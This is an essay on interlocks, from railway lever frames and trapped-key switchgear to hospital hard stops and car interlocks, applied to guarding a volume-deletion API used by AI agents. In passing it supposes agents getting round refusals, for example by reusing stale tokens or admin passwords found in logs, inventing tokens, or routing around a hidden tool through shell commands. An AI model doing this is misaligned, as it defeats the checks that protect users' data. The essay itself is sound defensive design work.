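The lock also has to cover every lever that can create the dangerous state. In the three-lever frame, the points and the signals restrict each other. If only `schedule_delete` is guarded, an agent could make a backup, schedule the deletion and then call `delete_backup`, leaving a pending deletion without a backup. To prevent this, the server must also refuse `delete_backup` while a deletion is pending. An old `delete_volume` tool that bypasses these guards would be like a lever that the frame doesn't lock. `cancel_delete`, however, is like returning a signal to danger and should be available throughout the seven days.

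Finally, a signalman's reasons for wanting to move a lever have no effect on whether the lever frame lets him. A language model can write a very plausible explanation of why this deletion is an exception. If the server accepts an `override_reason` argument, or uses another language model to judge the explanation, the outcome depends on persuasion again. Real exceptions will occur, and the company can let an authorized person handle them by a separate route that the agent can't use. Hall Road shows why that person should have to check the volume and its backup before proceeding.

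A basic interlocking controls what the signal shows, but a driver can still pass a signal at danger. The volume service's server has an advantage over the signal box here, because the software that refuses a deletion is also the software that would carry it out.

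## How does a trapped key prove that an earlier step was done?

In a signal box, steel bars can connect the levers because the levers stand side by side. In electrical plant, the circuit breaker that cuts off the power may be in a different room from the gate in front of the equipment. Engineers therefore connect the two with a key that fits a lock on each. A worker can remove the key from the breaker's lock only when the breaker is off and locked in that position, and the gate will not open without the key. (Electricians call a breaker "open" when it is off and "closed" when current can flow.)

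### From the breaker to the gate and back

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), the Indian edition of an international specification, describes the sequence for a breaker and a gate. While the breaker is closed, its lock traps the key. The worker opens the breaker and turns the key, which pushes out a bolt that holds the breaker open. The key comes out only after the bolt is in place. The worker takes it to the gate, turns it in the lock there and opens the gate, which traps the key again. To restore the power, the worker reverses the sequence by shutting the gate, removing the key, returning it to the breaker and withdrawing the bolt.

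The system is safe because its single key can be in only one place. The key is in the breaker's lock whenever the breaker is closed and in the gate's lock whenever the gate is open, so the breaker can't be closed while the gate is open.

The key is also more useful than a receipt, because it prevents the earlier step from being undone. At Quintinshill, the fireman's signature recorded a visit to the signal box but had no effect on the signals. A key taken from a breaker shows that someone opened the breaker. Nobody can close it again without the key, so a worker holding the key at the gate knows the breaker is still open.

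The same key can control an earthing switch, which connects the dead conductors to the ground before anyone touches them. Closing that switch onto a live conductor would cause a short circuit, so its lock requires the key from the breaker and traps it while the switch is closed. Once closed, the switch can release a second key, which opens the gate.

What the key proves depends on what releases it. For machines that keep turning after the power is off, the specification describes a lock with a solenoid, an electrically operated bolt, which holds the key until a monitor detects that the machine has stopped. The key then shows that the machine is at rest. Without the monitor, it would show only that someone had switched the machine off. If a machine stores energy, a timed device can hold the key until the energy has had time to dissipate. The delay in approach locking on the railway follows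 the same reasoning.

The specification also illustrates a mistake in which a designer fits a simple bolt lock to a door, intending the key to come out only when the door is shut and bolted. But the bolt can also slide out while the door is open, so a worker can remove the key and start the machine without shutting the door. The lock and key both work correctly, but the key's release depends on the position of the bolt instead of the position of the door.

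### Exchange boxes and several workers

Many machines have more than one source of energy and more than one door. For these machines, a key-exchange box traps one set of keys and releases another. In the simplest example from the Bureau of Indian Standards, inserting and turning key A releases keys B and C, and A stays trapped until both B and C are back.

A larger example is an industrial mixing machine with electric motors, compressed air, hydraulic pressure and a heavy weight that has to be pinned in place. Each hazard has its own key, which comes free only when that hazard is under control. The box releases the four access keys only when it holds all the hazard keys, so a worker who has forgotten the compressed air cannot open any door. A server can impose the same condition by requiring two tokens for one operation, perhaps one for a verified backup and another for the owner's approval.

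The exchange also protects people whom the operator can't see. HSE's *Locking devices*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a panel in which the key that isolates the machine releases a separate key for each gate. Whoever opens a gate remains responsible for its key, and the machine cannot start until that key is back in the panel. If several people enter the same area, each may need a key, so that one person who finishes early cannot restart the machine while a colleague is still inside.

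### Rival claims to the origin

Trapped keys were developed for railways before they were used in switchgear. James Edward Annett, of the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway, patented a portable key for locking railway levers in 1875, and the signalling firm Saxby and Farmer bought the patent in 1881. In France, Paul Bouré devised locks for controlling track switches in 1893. Their manufacturer later became STI, which still makes trapped-key interlocks.

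In electrical work, Sentric's *Switchgear control using trapped key interlocking* dates the switchgear business of the British firm Castell to 1922. Sentric's *Trapped Key Interlocking* credits the American firm Kirk with over 100 years of experience but gives no founding date. It also calls both firms' products the standard in switchgear for more than a century, which is consistent with the 1922 date for Castell. Sentric now owns Castell, Kirk and STI, so it has little reason to settle which came first. Neither Castell nor Kirk can have invented the principle, because Annett's patent is 47 years older than Castell's switchgear business.

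### Two keys for three breakers

One common arrangement uses the number of keys to limit how many breakers can be closed. Suppose a building has two electricity supplies, each feeding half of a switchboard. Breaker A connects the first supply, breaker B connects the second, and breaker C, the coupler, joins the two halves. Normally A and B are closed and C is open. If the second supply fails, the operator can open B and close C so the first supply feeds the whole board.

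Closing all three breakers would join the supplies. If their alternating voltages are out of step, a very large current can flow between them. Even if they are in step, a fault on the board could draw more current than the breakers are built to interrupt.

To prevent this, the engineer fits identical locks to the three breakers and provides two identical keys. A breaker can close only with a key trapped in its lock. In the table, 1 means closed and 0 means open.

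| A | B | C | Keys needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Everything is off |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | First supply feeds its own half |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Second supply feeds its own half |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Halves joined, with no supply |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Normal operation |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | First supply feeds both halves |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Second supply feeds both halves |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Supplies joined; cannot occur |

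The rule is A + B + C ≤ 2. Seven of the eight combinations of breaker positions satisfy it, and the eighth, with all three breakers closed, needs a third key that doesn't exist. Any two breakers may be closed, so limiting the number of keys is enough to enforce the rule, without the separate condition for each device that the railway frame has.

The keys also determine the order of a changeover. In normal operation both keys are trapped, so the operator has to open B to get a key for C. The half of the board that B was feeding therefore loses power while the operator moves the key, and a hospital, for instance, may need batteries to cover the gap. Closing C first would avoid the interruption, but it would create the dangerous position that the keys are meant to prevent.

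Sentric describes a variation with different keys. On a board with three supplies, the keys are coded AA and AB, and the coupler's lock, coded "A blank", accepts any key that begins with A. On the two-supply board, this scheme would still allow only two closed breakers, but each supply would have its own key. If AB were in the coupler, the operator couldn't use AA to close breaker B and would first have to swap the keys. Identical keys give the operator more freedom while keeping the limit of two.

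### What the standards require

The limit no longer holds once someone cuts a third key. The standards therefore cover duplicate keys at length, though they apply to machinery and not to all switchgear.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covered trapped-key interlocks in a technical specification, ISO/TS 19837:2018, to be used with ISO 14119, its general standard on interlocks for machine guards. The September 2024 edition of ISO 14119 absorbed the specification. Fortress Safety's *The New Edition of ISO 14119*, a manufacturer's summary, describes the specification as valid until further notice, but the catalogue entry for ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2018) shows that its withdrawal began on 6 December 2024. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the current British version of ISO 14119, contains the trapped-key rules in Annex K, which is normative, meaning that anyone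 claiming to follow the standard must comply with it. The standard now classes these locks as Type 5 interlocking devices.

The 2018 text survives in the edition that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted a few months before the withdrawal. It requires a way to prevent accidental duplication of key codes, with a register for each location and organization. Second-hand and mobile machines need particular care, since they may arrive with a code already in use. Even a very large number of possible codes is "no substitute for key code control".

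Fortress Safety offers more than 200,000 different key cuts and keeps a database of where each one is. If it instead assigned 200,000 cuts at random, the chance that at least two of a site's *n* keys matched would be about 1 − e^(−n(n−1)/400,000), or roughly 2.4% for 100 keys and 50% for 530. A match between two unrelated machines could let a worker isolate one and enter the other.

To prevent deliberate copying, the 2018 text requires that nobody but the original manufacturer should be able to reproduce a key easily, for instance with hand tools or at an ordinary locksmith's. An organization that keeps spare or master keys must put them under management control, and may use a spare only to replace a lost or damaged key. The lock must also hold a trapped key against a pull of up to 250 newtons, about the weight of 25 kilograms. *Principles for the testing and certification of Trapped key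 interlocking systems* (2025), from the German certification body BG ETEM, is slightly stricter about copying and requires that a locksmith not be able to duplicate the key at all. BG ETEM's testers try to defeat the locks by hand or with everyday objects, without any deep understanding of how the locks work.

The final draft of the current standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses an interlock. Such objects include coins, adhesive tape, wire, screwdrivers, and uncontrolled spare and master keys. Using a spare key is therefore foreseeable, and the designer has to account for it. For a software agent, the readily available objects are whatever it can read, such as an old token in a log or an administrator's password in a configuration file.

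### Building a token that works like a key

In the volume service, `verify_backup` returns a token that `schedule_delete` requires. The token would be a poor one if `verify_backup` returned the word "verified" as soon as the agent called it, and `schedule_delete` accepted that word.

This token has the same fault as the bolt lock on the open door, because the agent can get it without a good backup. The server should issue the token only after reading the copy and confirming that it matches the volume.

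The agent could also skip `verify_backup` and write "verified" itself. To prevent this, the server can issue a long random value and look it up when the agent presents it. Alternatively, the server can attach a message authentication code (MAC) to the token's contents *m*. It calculates this tag as *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), where *k* is a secret that only the server has. If the agent changes even one character of *m*, the tag no longer matches, and the agent cannot calculate a new one without *k*.

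An unforgeable token is still dangerous if it works on any volume. An agent could verify the backup of a small test volume, then use the token to delete the customer database. The token, or the server's record of it, must therefore specify the volume, the backup and the permitted operation, much as a key's code restricts it to certain locks.

Copying is harder to deal with. When a worker takes a metal key away, the breaker's lock is left empty, but when a server sends a token, copies remain in the harness, the model's context and may well remain in a log. Suppose an agent uses its token to schedule a deletion, a person cancels the deletion, and the company keeps using the volume for a month. If the token still works, an agent that finds it in the log can schedule the deletion again, relying on a backup that is a month old.

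The server cannot prevent a token from being copied, but it can ensure that each token works only once. It keeps a record of each token and marks it as used when `schedule_delete` accepts it. The server must check and update the record in a single, indivisible operation. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass the check before the token is marked as used. If the company runs several servers, they must share the record, or each could accept the same token once.

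Finally, the token has to keep the earlier step in force, just as the breaker can't be closed while its key is removed. The server should protect the backup from the moment it issues the token. If it refused `delete_backup` only while a deletion was pending, an agent could delete the backup after receiving the token and before using it. The server also has to account for new data written to the volume after the backup. It could make the volume read-only when it issues the token, or have `schedule_delete` refuse if anything has changed since the backup.

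Once the agent has used the token, the server in effect holds it while the deletion is pending, just as an open gate traps its key. `cancel_delete` reverses the sequence, but the server shouldn't return the token the way a lock returns a key. The volume may be in use again within minutes, so a later deletion needs a new verification. If nobody cancels, `purge` destroys the data after seven days, and the deletion can't be reversed. The backup may then be the only remaining copy, and the company has to decide how long to keep protecting it.

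Tokens have a practical advantage over keys because they can expire. If a worker loses a key, a breaker may stay locked open until somebody finds a spare. An agent may also lose a token, but the server can give every unused token an expiry time. After that, the server can reject the token and release its hold on the backup without issuing a duplicate.

### Signed mandates for payments

In the volume service, one server both issues the token and checks it. The server needs a record of used tokens anyway, so the token can be just a random value that points to that record. Signatures are more useful when one organization has to rely on a step done at another.

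Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is a scheme of this kind for purchases made by agents, and it uses signed records called mandates. In version 0.1, if the user is present, the merchant signs a cart listing the exact items and price, and the user approves it with a signature from their own device, which forms the Cart Mandate. A Payment Mandate, linked to the cart, shows the payment network and the card issuer that an agent was involved. If the user will be absent, they sign an Intent Mandate beforehand, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time. Later versions may arrange these records differently.

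The signatures serve the same purpose as the key's shape. An agent can't raise the price in a signed cart without invalidating the signature, and the merchant can prove afterwards what the user approved. But a signature doesn't show that the user read the cart, just as the fireman's signature at Quintinshill didn't show that the signalman had protected the train. The Intent Mandate also permits a range of purchases, like the lock that accepts any key beginning with A, so the agent has more room to choose badly within its terms.

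Signing doesn't prevent copying, since a copy of a mandate has the same valid signature as the original. Version 0.1 therefore includes a unique identifier and a short expiry time in the merchant's authorization, and suggests 5 to 15 minutes. The identifier prevents a second use only if whoever processes the payment records it and rejects it the next time. The mandates also have no counterpart to the key trapped in the gate. Once the payment goes through, undoing it requires a refund, which is a new transaction and may depend on the merchant's agreement.

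## How well have forcing functions worked on people?

Accident reports show how an interlock can fail, but not how much difference it usually makes. To measure that, researchers have to compare people who use an interlock with people who do the same task without one. They have done this in hospitals and cars, and in two cases they assigned people to the groups at random.

### A blocked prescription

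Warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Strom, Schinnar, Aberra and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested an alert at two Philadelphia hospitals that blocked clinicians' orders for the two drugs together and displayed an explanation. Clinicians in the control group saw no alert, but a pharmacist telephoned them about the risk, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

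The trial called the alert a "nearly hard stop" because a clinician could override it by phoning the pharmacy or by telling the computer that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular type of pneumonia. Penn Medicine, the hospitals' parent organisation, describes such an override as "deliberately inconvenient".

The analysis covered 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, randomly assigned to two groups of almost equal size. A response counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians in the alert group responded successfully to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%). Those in the control group met the same standard on 20 of the 148 occasions (13.5%) when the alert would have appeared.

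The proportion of reorders fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. After adjustment, the odds of reordering in the alert group were 0.12 times those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, mistakenly describe this 88% fall in the odds as clinicians being 88% less likely to reorder. The alert worked best in its first three months, but the two groups still differed at the end.

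The alert also delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. One received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who should have had it as a preventive treatment did not get it. Another received warfarin one day late, and the fourth received it three days late. The alerts involved only 52 patients, so if these four were among them, about one in 13 had a delay or omission. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delay or omission could have caused.

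The university's ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial after six months. Earlier, the board had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that they don't know whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed how many patients bled after receiving both drugs.

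### Hard stops and soft stops elsewhere

One trial of one pair of drugs can't show how well hard stops work in general. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviews the wider evidence and defines a hard stop as an alert that prevents an action altogether or allows it only with a third party's override.

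TechTarget, a technology news publisher, reports that 11 of the 15 studies that measured the delivery of care found an improvement, but only half of those that measured patients' health did. This difference is plausible, because a hard stop controls an order directly but affects a patient's health only if the order would have affected it. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which warn without blocking, and three favoured hard stops. These counts don't show how large the improvements were, and hospitals may be more inclined to publish their successes.

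Soft stops are weak because people can override them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, another systematic review, cites a finding that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. It also cites evidence that many alerts aren't clinically relevant, so clinicians are often right to override them, but they get used to doing so. Making every such alert a hard stop would prevent this but would also block many correct prescriptions.

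### Seat belts in 1974

The United States tried a hard stop on a much larger scale. From August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new cars to have an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Earlier cars had only a light and a buzzer, which drivers defeated by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it. The interlock required people to sit down before fastening their belts.

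The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that observers at 138 sites found belts in use by 59% of drivers of 1974 cars, 28% in 1973 cars with the buzzer, and 23% in 1972 cars with no reminder. It also cites an NHTSA study in 19 cities that found 67% in 1974 cars and 28% in 1973 cars. Drivers were not randomly assigned to cars, but a difference of one model year is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

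A test in rental cars, before the rule, had been less encouraging. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock, 49% to 51% with two kinds of reminder, and 23% with no system. The difference between the interlock and the reminders was not statistically significant. Reminders may have done so well because people are less likely to tamper with a rented car. If so, much of the interlock's advantage in private cars came from being harder to defeat.

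The seat belt interlock was too easy to defeat to stay effective for long. In some cars, owners could disable it by unplugging one connector, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. Belt use fell as more owners disconnected the system. They also had good reasons to dislike it. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could register as an unbelted person and stop the car from starting, and the bypass button that manufacturers provided for faults sometimes failed too. The interlock also prevented drivers from idling the engine or moving the car slowly without a belt.

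In October 1974, 14 months after the rule took effect, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring the interlock, which worked but annoyed people, and let owners remove it. The replacement was a light and chime that lasted four to eight seconds and annoyed almost nobody. It had no measurable effect in a later test with rental cars, where 13.1% of drivers with an eight-second version wore lap and shoulder belts, against 12.8% with no reminder.

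### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock requires the driver to breathe into a device before the car will start. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving* gives the usual limit as a blood alcohol concentration of 0.02% to 0.04%. Most drivers who have an interlock have been convicted of drink-driving. Many devices require further samples during the journey, in case a sober friend gave the first.

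In a randomised trial described in the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks*, 17 of 698 offenders (2.4%) in the interlock group reoffended, compared with 46 of 689 (6.7%) in the control group, a reduction of 64%. A review of 15 studies, described in Safety+Health's *Ignition interlocks reduce alcohol-impaired driving*, found that drivers with an interlock had a median of 67% fewer re-arrests than drivers with suspended licences.

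The evidence is less favourable after the device is removed. *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism*, a Cochrane review, found no evidence of a continuing effect, and in the review of 15 studies re-arrests returned to about the level of the comparison groups. The New Zealand ministry mentions two later studies that found some lasting benefit. WSIPP, a public policy institute in Washington State, analysed programmes for repeat offenders and found that the effect shrank by 38% after removal. The studies differ on how much of the effect lasts, but it is clearly strongest while the interlock is installed.

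### The gear lever and the brake pedal

The interlock that keeps a car in Park until the driver presses the brake began as a response to accidents in which a driver started the car, shifted into Drive or Reverse, and found it accelerating at full power while the brake seemed to do nothing. Investigators almost never found a fault that could explain it. They concluded that most of these drivers were pressing the accelerator, believing it was the brake, and pressed harder as the car sped up.

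Audi invented the interlock and began adding it to existing cars in 1986. Wolfgang Reinhart of NHTSA evaluated it using accidents that drivers had reported to the agency, in a paper for *The Fourteenth International Technical Conference on Enhanced Safety of Vehicles* (1994). The table gives reported accidents per 100,000 automatic cars sold.

| Model year | Without the interlock | With the interlock |
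|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| 1989 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 1991 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 1992 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

Figures can be compared only within a row, because older cars had more time to accumulate accidents. The reduction grows from about a fifth for 1988 models to three quarters for 1992 models. Reinhart explains that the reduction was smaller for 1988 models because only models with a history of such accidents had the interlock that year.

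The figures come from voluntary complaints, and the cars with and without interlocks were different models. Reinhart also compared Audi 5000s before and after the company fitted the interlock and found 2.8 times as many accidents without it. But heavy publicity in 1986 and 1987 encouraged drivers to report accidents, which may have inflated the earlier figure.

The circumstances of the accidents are more convincing evidence. For 1991 and 1992 models without the interlock, 64 of 91 reports with a known gear change described the trouble starting as the driver shifted out of Park. For those with the interlock, only 8 of 40 did. The accidents that the interlock was designed to prevent had largely disappeared. Reinhart attributes the eight remaining reports partly to drivers' confused memories.

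Drivers seem to have accepted this interlock without resistance. About 98% of 2008 models were due to have it, two years before it became compulsory, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 114, Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2009). In one study that Reinhart cites, 35% of drivers had no foot on the brake when they shifted out of Park, so the interlock did require many people to change what they did. But pressing the brake takes only a moment and is nearly always what the driver should do anyway. Norman's warning about nuisance applies much more to the seat-belt interlock, which also stopped people who only wanted to warm up the engine.

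### What depends on people and what depends on the task

All of these devices changed behaviour substantially, but none eliminated the error. Clinicians could phone the pharmacy, car owners could unplug a connector, a convicted driver could borrow another car, and any driver could still hit the wrong pedal after leaving Park. How much each device helped depended heavily on what other routes remained open. The same should apply to agents, since a guard on `schedule_delete` doesn't stop an agent from calling an unguarded `delete_volume`.

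Other findings probably depend on human psychology. An agent doesn't resent an interlock or campaign against it, and it hasn't seen months of irrelevant alerts before it reads a refusal. The hospital alert's decline after three months therefore may not carry over to agents. However, an agent can look for a way around a refusal simply because its task is unfinished, and the developers who maintain the system can still get annoyed.

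The alcohol studies raise the question of whether a forcing function teaches anything. Reinhart thought the brake interlock would help drivers form a habit, but he didn't test this. A refused tool call normally leaves the underlying model unchanged, so the next run starts with nothing learned from the refusal unless the harness saves a note or a developer trains the model on such refusals. A company that removes its guard because agents have stopped triggering it should expect even less lasting benefit than the alcohol programmes had.

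The brake interlock's success seems to depend mostly on the structure of the task. The interlock checks one condition at the moment the error would do damage, and the correct action satisfies that condition with almost no effort. Requiring a backup token at the moment of deletion has the same structure, but experiments on agents are needed to find out whether it works as well on them.

### The legitimate exception

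The problem most likely to carry over to software agents is that a guard can block a correct action its designer failed to allow for. If the guard's condition is wrong for a particular case, the server will refuse the action however careful the agent is.

In the hospital trial, the designers anticipated that some patients would need both drugs, but clinicians used the computer's built-in exception only seven times. One of the four affected patients went without the antibiotic as a preventive treatment, a use at least close to what the exception covered. The alert's wording may have contributed. It told clinicians with an urgent need for the antibiotic to call the pharmacy. It told those ordering warfarin only to discontinue the antibiotic, with no advice for patients who needed both, and two of the four delays were delays of warfarin.

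A more unusual exception to the brake interlock involves a BMW feature that parks a car by remote control. NHTSA had to consider whether a rule about pressing the brake pedal prohibited it. Congress made the interlock compulsory to stop cars from rolling away after someone, especially a child, accidentally shifts them out of Park. BMW's feature addresses that danger with sensors that stop the car if they detect a person or object in its path.

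The volume service would also have exceptions. If a customer exercises a legal right to have personal data erased, the guard on `schedule_delete` would still require a fresh backup, creating another copy of the data the company has to destroy. If damage makes part of the volume unreadable, no copy will pass `verify_backup`, so the agent can never obtain a token and the company keeps paying for a useless disk.

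How much such cases matter depends on the cost of a wrongful refusal. Let *p* be the proportion of blocked requests that are legitimate, *D* the average cost of blocking one of those, and *H* the average harm avoided by blocking a mistaken one. Blocking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*H* > *pD*, or equivalently *p* < *H*/(*H* + *D*)

If a wrongly delayed deletion costs $20 in storage and staff time, and a mistaken one costs $100,000 in lost data, blocking saves money as long as more than about 2 in 10,000 blocked requests are mistaken. At the hospital, both errors could be severe, because a delayed drug and a dangerous combination can each kill a patient. A missed legal deadline for erasing data would make the cost of delay, *D*, much larger than $20.

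A separate route for exceptions reduces *D* if people can find it and it works, which wasn't true of the bypass button in some 1974 cars. The refusal from `schedule_delete` should therefore include instructions for referring the case to a person, even when the backup itself is the problem. Otherwise, the agent may report that it couldn't complete the task, or just end its run, and the request may go no further.

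The company also needs to follow up refused requests. The trial's investigators found the four patients because the ethics board required them to check every month for delayed treatment. If they had counted only the prescriptions that the alert prevented, the alert would have looked entirely successful.

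## How is an interlock built into an API?

An API (application programming interface) is the set of operations that a server offers to other programs. Online shops use an API with an interlock when they charge a card in two steps. The shop first requests authorisation, and the customer's bank sets the money aside. The shop then sends a capture request to collect the money, usually when it ships the goods. Stripe, a large payment processor, keeps a status for each payment. In a two-step charge, a successful authorisation changes the status to `requires_capture`, and Stripe returns an error if the shop tries to capture a payment with any other status. The shop can also cancel the payment, which releases the money. If the shop neither captures nor cancels the payment, the authorisation expires after a few days.

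An interlock can only enforce the order of steps that its server records. Stripe's server has no record of whether the goods have left the warehouse, so a shop can capture the money without shipping anything. The company with the volume service therefore has to decide what its server will record before writing any guards.

### States and transitions

For each volume, the server stores a state and a version number, which rises by one whenever the data change. It keeps at most one backup per volume and records which version the backup contains. The state is `no_backup` when the volume has no backup, `backed_up` when it has an unchecked backup, `verified` when the server has checked the backup and issued a token, `pending` when an agent has scheduled the deletion, and `purged` when the data are gone.

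| State | Operation | Guard | Next state | Refusal message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `no_backup` | `make_backup` | None | `backed_up` | |
| `no_backup` | `schedule_delete` | Always refuse | | No backup exists. Call `make_backup`. |
| `backed_up` | `verify_backup` | Copy is intact and matches the volume's version | `verified` | The backup is damaged or out of date. Call `make_backup`. |
| `backed_up` | `schedule_delete` | Always refuse | | The backup is unverified. Call `verify_backup`. |
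| `backed_up` | `delete_backup` | None | `no_backup` | |
| `backed_up` or `verified` | `make_backup` | Copy is damaged or out of date | `backed_up` | No error: the server returns the existing copy. |
| `verified` | `verify_backup` | Caller already holds the token | `verified` | Another agent holds the token until 15:00. |
| `verified` | `schedule_delete` | Token is valid, copy exists, and volume still has the token's version | `pending` | The volume has changed since the backup. Call `make_backup`. |
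| `verified` or `pending` | `delete_backup` | Always refuse | | A deletion depends on this backup. |
| `pending` | `schedule_delete` | Same token as before | `pending` | A deletion is already pending for 14 October. |
| `pending` | `cancel_delete` | None | `backed_up` | |
| `pending` | `purge` (clock only) | Seven days have passed and copy exists | `purged` | The server keeps the volume and alerts a person. |
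| `purged` | `delete_backup` | Owner has approved | `purged` | This is the only copy. Ask the owner. |

The server refuses any combination of state and operation that isn't in the table. If the designer forgot a case, an agent will get stuck, which is annoying but less serious than losing the data. When an agent replaces an old backup, the server keeps the old copy until the new one is complete, then cancels any token for the old one. If nobody uses a token within an hour, the server cancels it and returns the volume to `backed_up`.

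Now suppose a user asks an agent to delete `vol-7`, which is at version 58 and has no backup.

| Agent's call | Server's response | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `schedule_delete` without a token | Refuses: no backup exists, call `make_backup` | `no_backup` |
| `make_backup` | Copies version 58 and returns the identifier `bk-c41e` | `backed_up` |
| `schedule_delete` with `bk-c41e` as the token | Refuses: this is a backup's identifier, call `verify_backup` | `backed_up` |
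| `verify_backup` | Checks the copy and returns a token for version 58 | `verified` |
| `schedule_delete` with the token | Schedules the deletion for 14 October and mentions `cancel_delete` | `pending` |

The agent made two mistakes and recovered from both without knowing the order in advance. The first refusal would have been less helpful if the schema had marked the token as required. Software that checks the schema might then have rejected the call with "missing argument: token", and the agent might have invented a token. The company can avoid this by making the token optional in the schema and having the server refuse calls that lack it.

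### Hiding the operation or refusing the call

The company could instead hide `schedule_delete` until a verified backup exists. The harness would have to do this, since a server that follows the Model Context Protocol can't. But an agent that can't see the tool may conclude that the service can't delete volumes, and then give up or look for another way, such as a shell command.

Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this choice in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*. Their agents handled customers' requests at a simulated bank and had to verify a customer's identity before changing anything. In one version, a state machine around the agent determined which phase the conversation was in and offered only that phase's tools. In another, the agent could see every tool, but the software intercepted any change attempted before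 a successful identity check and prompted the agent to verify the customer. The table gives the results for one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

| Version | Tasks with an unauthorised change | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No interlock | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| Tools limited by phase | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| All tools visible, early changes blocked | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The phase-based version failed to prevent unauthorised changes because its guard depended on the phase, which the software sometimes got wrong. The blocking version checked each change directly, and none of its 467 changes came too early, as expected of software built to block early changes. The more useful result is that the agent completed about as many tasks as before, although the average cost per task rose from $0.009 to $0.022.

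The experiment doesn't show how much harm hiding tools does by itself, because the phase-based version also gave the model extra instructions, limited its retries and dictated whether it should reply with text or a tool call. Lim and colleagues also ran each task only once. But the results suggest that a state machine should be based on facts about the thing it protects, such as whether a backup exists, rather than on guesses about what the agent is trying to do.

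It makes sense for the volume service to show `schedule_delete` from the start, with a description that mentions the token. `purge` is better hidden, because no agent may ever call it.

### What a refusal should contain

An agent needs to know the current state, the guard it failed to meet and the operation that would help. The server could send all three in a short structured message:

```json
{
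  "refused": "schedule_delete",
  "volume": "vol-7",
  "state": "no_backup",
  "unmet_guard": "Version 58 has no verified backup.",
  "next_operation": "make_backup",
  "if_impossible": "Ask the storage team to review this deletion."
}
```

The state helps an agent that has lost track of its earlier calls or is taking over from another agent. The unmet guard shows whether repeating the same call could ever work. The last field is for cases such as a damaged volume that nobody can back up.

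The designer has to choose `next_operation` carefully. Suppose an agent is clearing out old backups and tries to delete one while a deletion is pending. Calling `cancel_delete` would remove the obstacle, so a server programmed to return any operation that unblocks the request might suggest it. The agent could then cancel a deletion that somebody wanted, just to delete a backup. In its refusal, the server should instead tell the agent to leave the backup alone and give the date of the deletion.

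A refusal that includes the current state can also reveal too much. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026), an individual's proposal for safer updates by people and automated programs, requires the server to check the caller's permissions before disclosing that state. Otherwise an agent from another company could learn about a volume by making requests that it knows will fail.

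### Repeated calls and several agents

Suppose the server schedules a deletion but the network fails before the response reaches the agent. The agent can't tell whether the call worked, so it sends the same token again. A server that accepted each token only once would reject the retry, and the agent might make another backup and start again.

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. The server can make `schedule_delete` idempotent by recording which deletion each token authorised. If that deletion is still pending, the server returns its original response. If somebody has since cancelled it, the server refuses the call, because the original response would falsely indicate that the deletion was still pending. Repeated calls to `make_backup` return the existing copy as long as the data haven't changed, and repeated calls to `verify_backup` return the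 same token to the same agent.

This approach doesn't work for every API. Two identical requests to charge a customer $4 might be one request sent twice or payments for two coffees. Payment APIs therefore let the caller attach an idempotency key, a unique value that stays the same when the caller retries a request and changes for a new one. It's better if the harness creates these keys, since a model may write a fresh key for a retry or reuse an old one for a new purchase.

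Idempotency prevents repeated calls from doing damage, but they still waste time and money. In a separate test of small open models, Lim and colleagues found that Gemma-4 reached its step limit in 82 of 92 runs, and all 82 contained an identical call repeated at least five times. In one run it looked up the same customer 27 times and did nothing else. The stronger models almost never did this. A harness can count identical calls and, after three or four, stop the run or pass it to a person.

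If agents A and B both want to delete the same volume, B's call to `make_backup` returns the copy that A made, and B's call to `verify_backup` fails because A holds the token. Once A has scheduled the deletion, B learns that it is already pending, so B has nothing left to do.

If both agents somehow sent valid tokens at the same moment, a single database command could make the check and the change indivisible:

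```sql
UPDATE volumes
SET state = 'pending', used_token = :token
WHERE id = 'vol-7'
  AND state = 'verified'
  AND version = :token_version;
```

The database processes one of the two commands first and changes one row. By the time it processes the other, the state is `pending`, so no row matches and the server refuses. Before running this command, the software must also check the token and confirm that the copy exists.

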